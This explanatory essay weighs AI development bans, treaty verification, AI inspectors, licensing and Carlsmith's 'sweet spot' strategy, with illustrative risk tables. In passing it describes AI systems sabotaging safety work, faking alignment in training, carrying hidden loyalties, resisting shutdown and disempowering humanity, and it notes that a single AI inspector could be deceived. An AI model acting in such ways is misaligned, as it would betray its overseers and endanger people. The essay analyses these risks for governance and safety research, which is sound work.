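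Somebody also has to judge whether the conditions hold. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this would be fairly easy within one country. America's aviation regulator can study a manufacturer's secrets and approve its aircraft without building aircraft itself or passing the secrets to a competitor. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator. If the United States asked an international body to approve its next AI system, it might have to show its best methods to officials who secretly worked for China. Any hidden Chinese project could then use those methods, which would shorten how long the ban could last.

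Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto a decision of the governing council. Whichever country was behind would have a reason to call the other's system unsafe until it had caught up. The two countries could remove that motive by sharing all their methods, but Carlsmith expects the leader's security officials to resist giving away something so valuable. They could also agree to a ban with no procedure for ending it. He considers the lack of an ending procedure a serious flaw, because fewer governments would join and he doubts a ban could hold for decades.

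Very strict conditions would keep people exposed to dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, and a 0.75% yearly chance that an average person dies. On those figures, he estimates that another year's delay is worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival if it reduces the risk from misalignment by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the reduction would have to be about 1 percentage point.

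He thinks alignment research could easily make that much progress for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom favored less delay in a 2026 analysis that counted only the interests of people now living. By Carlsmith's account, a delay of more than a few years is rarely good for them, even if the initial risk is 99%, because what matters is how fast the risk falls. On either view, a government that insisted on mathematical proof of safety could wait too long.

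The ban must also allow the alignment research it is meant to protect. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith would have AI do much of the work. The treaty would then have to allow researchers to use capable models and plenty of computing power. Scher and colleagues doubt that this approach would solve alignment quickly. Early AGIs might not be able to do it, and more capable ones would be more likely to succeed but also more dangerous to use.

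Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time a ban provides to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers could solve alignment later. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, including the time those researchers would need to solve alignment. Copying human brains into computers could produce faster researchers, but he believes the technology is still far away, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. This plan therefore needs a much longer ban than one that relies on AI researchers.

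### Aligned AI as the treaty's inspector

Aligned AI could help with the shortage of neutral inspectors. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* suggests that AI might negotiate agreements, design chips that report how their owners use them, inspect sites without revealing private information, and disable dangerous projects by hacking them. In the extreme case, it could help the armed forces of the countries enforcing the treaty.

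Suppose the United States and China jointly choose a model and run it on computers both have examined. The model reads each country's AI code and training records, and reports only whether it has found forbidden work. The council then decides whether to send human inspectors, impose sanctions or authorize an attack. Neither country has to show its methods to the other's officials, so the same arrangement could help decide when to lift a ban.

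Barten thinks a state could realistically use aligned AI in this way, but he considers getting regulation in place much more urgent than developing a "pretty far-fetched" way to enforce it. Herd hopes that the first groups to control AGI will declare a moratorium and enforce it together, which is a version of the same plan with much stronger systems.

Both countries would have to be sure that the model had no secret loyalty to the other. They could train it together on data they had both checked, but current methods can't reliably reveal a hidden loyalty, and whoever planted a well-hidden one would gain a great deal. Depending on a single model also creates a new weakness, because a violator who learned to deceive it could do so everywhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, reports that it is still largely unclear how to combine verification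 methods so that they cover one another's weak points instead of creating new ones. An AI inspector would be safer as an addition to human inspectors, whistleblowers and spies than as a replacement for them.

More fundamentally, the ban forbids the AI systems that would be most useful for enforcing it. Existing models, which the draft treaty lets owners keep running at monitored sites, might be good enough to review code. But finding a well-hidden state project, or disabling one that could defend itself, could require a much more capable AI. Governments could let only the inspectors train such a system, but the inspectors would then control the most powerful AI in the world, and thieves would know where to find it. And if the ban prevents anyone from building a strong aligned AI, no one will have one to use for a pivotal act if the ban begins to fail.

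### Licensed AI and the sweet spot

Governments could instead license AI development. A company would have to show a regulator that its next system was safe before building it, and people would use the approved systems to strengthen the world's defences. Carlsmith prefers a series of such approvals to a single long pause followed by a renewed race. Companies would have to meet the requirements again at each new level of ability, and regulators could relax them if illegal projects were catching up.

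Carlsmith describes two feedback loops to explain what the approved systems would be for. In the capabilities loop, AI speeds up AI research, which produces more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that they can already use safely to improve alignment methods, risk measurement and the means of restraining development, so that they can safely use the next, more capable AI. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back.

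The best time for this work would be what he calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to make the world much safer but cannot disempower humanity given the defences in place. The table lists his five steps, what each needs and how it could fail.

| Step | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the sweet spot | Defences that deny the AI any route to a takeover | AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful for safety |
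| Stay there as long as possible | Restraint by every leading developer | One developer goes ahead, or progress is too fast for anyone to stop in time |
| Get useful safety work from the AI | People who can tell good work from bad | The AI makes errors that nobody notices, or deliberately sabotages the work |
| Do a very large amount of it | Money and computing power | Companies spend both on making AI more capable |
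| Leave with better methods and defences | A sound judgement that they are good enough | The regulator approves the next system too early |

Carlsmith names three core objections to his proposal: possible sabotage, the difficulty of evaluating the work, and the danger from the AI itself. He doesn't claim to have resolved them. He expects people to eventually leave the sweet spot for what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI can disempower humanity and people rely on it not to want to. Any guardian strong enough to defend the world against a capable optimizer is probably in that zone.

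One reader objected that Carlsmith's proposal tracks how far a single developer can safely go, while humanity's survival depends on every developer. Carlsmith replied that he had noted this elsewhere and had simplified on purpose. The objection is still a good reason to combine his proposal with licensing, because a careful company's progress around the safety loop doesn't slow a careless one. Licensing would have to stop unlicensed developers, so it needs nearly all the systems for finding chips and hidden projects that Barten has in mind.

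Licensed companies could also release dangerous systems. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a "dangerous valley" in *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but too risky for everyone else. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion in a disaster, so a 0.1% chance of one costs it $1 billion on average, which a successful product would easily cover. If the disaster would kill everyone, the same 0.1% chance means eight million expected deaths. Better alignment can push a system into the valley by making it just reliable enough to sell. The natural remedy is a regulator that can refuse a licence, provided the company cannot hide the remaining faults.

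Defences also take time to build. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack important computer systems before other AI has finished securing them, and they think some attacks will remain too hard to defend against. Regulators could shorten that period by letting defenders use each new system before the public does. Early access would not help against a weapon with no practical defence, so regulators would have to refuse any system able to produce such a weapon.

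### When a delay stops helping

Researchers disagree about when a ban should begin. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains an AI that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to police existing models too. Carlsmith sees some reason to wait. If governments will tolerate only a few years of restraint, those years would achieve more in the sweet spot, when AI could do far more safety research. But he grants that promises to race to the edge of danger and then stop deserve scepticism, and that an early agreement might make later ones easier by giving governments practice. He also notes that if restraint stops AI from becoming more capable, the safety loop cannot use more capable AI either.

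A ban becomes less effective over time. Carlsmith calculates that, at the rate of algorithmic improvement Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to match a leader who had paused, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, but thinks AI researchers could speed it up again. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing a disaster for a few years, and possibly a fair bit longer.

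Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden training run take over a hundred times as long. A three-month run would then take 25 years. But if methods kept improving 3× a year, a violator could wait three years and then finish the run in eleven months.

The table combines these rates, using illustrative numbers, to show the total chance of catastrophe for bans of different lengths. When the ban begins at year 0, lifting it would carry a 40% chance of catastrophe at some later point, and alignment research steadily lowers that figure. Secret projects start with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe during the ban, and this chance doubles every three years as methods improve. Other existential dangers add 0.1% a year. In the last two columns, AI inspectors slow the growth of the danger from secret projects, so that it doubles every six years.

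| Ban ends after | Research halves the risk every 5 years | Research halves it every 20 years | Every 5 years, with AI inspectors | Every 20 years, with AI inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 years | 21% | 35% | 21% | 34% |
| 10 years | 14% | 32% | 13% | 30% |
| 15 years | 18% | 34% | 10% | 28% |
| 20 years | 38% | 49% | 12% | 28% |

With fast research and no AI inspectors, the best time to end the ban is after about eleven years. After that, each year adds more danger from secret projects than research removes. By year 20 the ban has lost nearly all its value, even though alignment is much better understood by then. AI inspectors make a longer ban worthwhile, but they matter less than faster research and make little difference in the first ten years, when secret projects are still weak. This supports Carlsmith's view that a ban should generously support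 alignment work, as long as the work doesn't also speed up the secret projects.

The timeline also assumes that alignment research can keep reducing the danger that remains after the ban. If Barten is right, research alone can't do this, because careless builders would return as soon as governments lifted the ban. Governments would then have to replace the ban with licensing.

### Whether two imperfect routes make a strong one

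A combined plan can have the weaknesses of both routes. It may need a treaty that rivals obey, intrusive inspections, a solution to alignment and a guardian that people can trust with enormous power. When every step has to succeed, adding steps makes failure more likely. If a ban has a 60% chance of lasting long enough, researchers have a 60% chance of solving alignment in that time, and governments have an 80% chance of judging the result correctly, the whole plan has a 29% chance of working.

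The routes can also weaken each other. Violators can hide forbidden work under exemptions for alignment research, and restrictions on computing power slow alignment researchers. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security. A government that believed it had a reliable guardian might stop paying for inspections and discover the guardian's faults only when it needed the ban again.

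Some parts of a combined plan are backups for one another, so the plan fails only if they all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety method that has a 1% chance of failure with ten that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, and any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still 10%, ten times what it is with the single more reliable method.

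Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI against seven conditions that might defeat them, to find out how independent real methods are. Three of the cheapest methods, which train a model on feedback from people, another AI or a weaker supervisor, are vulnerable to the same five conditions. For example, all three might fail if judging an AI's work is about as hard as doing it, or if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.

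Two other methods complement each other better. One has AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the other finds and alters the patterns inside a model that represent concepts such as honesty. The only weakness they clearly share is that what a model learns in alignment training might lead it to behave dangerously in new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and nobody has shown that the two methods work together in a leading model.

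They left governance out of the comparison, but consider it a promising extra layer because it works so differently from training. A ban and a guardian fail for partly different reasons. For example, a smuggler could hide chips from inspectors, or the guardian could have flawed values, and neither failure would cause the other. But a sudden jump in AI capability could defeat both, by letting small secret projects succeed and by producing a hostile system that the guardian had not prepared for. A worsening rivalry between the United States and China could also defeat both, since each government might leave the treaty and rush its own guardian into service.

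Suppose that the ban and the guardian each have a 20% chance of failing, and that either is enough if it works. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 4%. If 5 percentage points of each one's 20% come from a shared disaster that would defeat both, that chance rises to about 7%. This is still much safer than relying on either alone, but most of the remaining risk comes from the shared disaster. Adding a third layer exposed to the same disaster could not bring the total below 5%.

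Independence therefore has to be part of the design. Inspectors who could count chips and interview witnesses without the guardian's help would provide some protection if the guardian were misaligned. Dung and Mai recommend funding research on methods that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often than the leading ones. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve so developers could switch to a different kind of training if, for instance, their systems began to resist being shut down.
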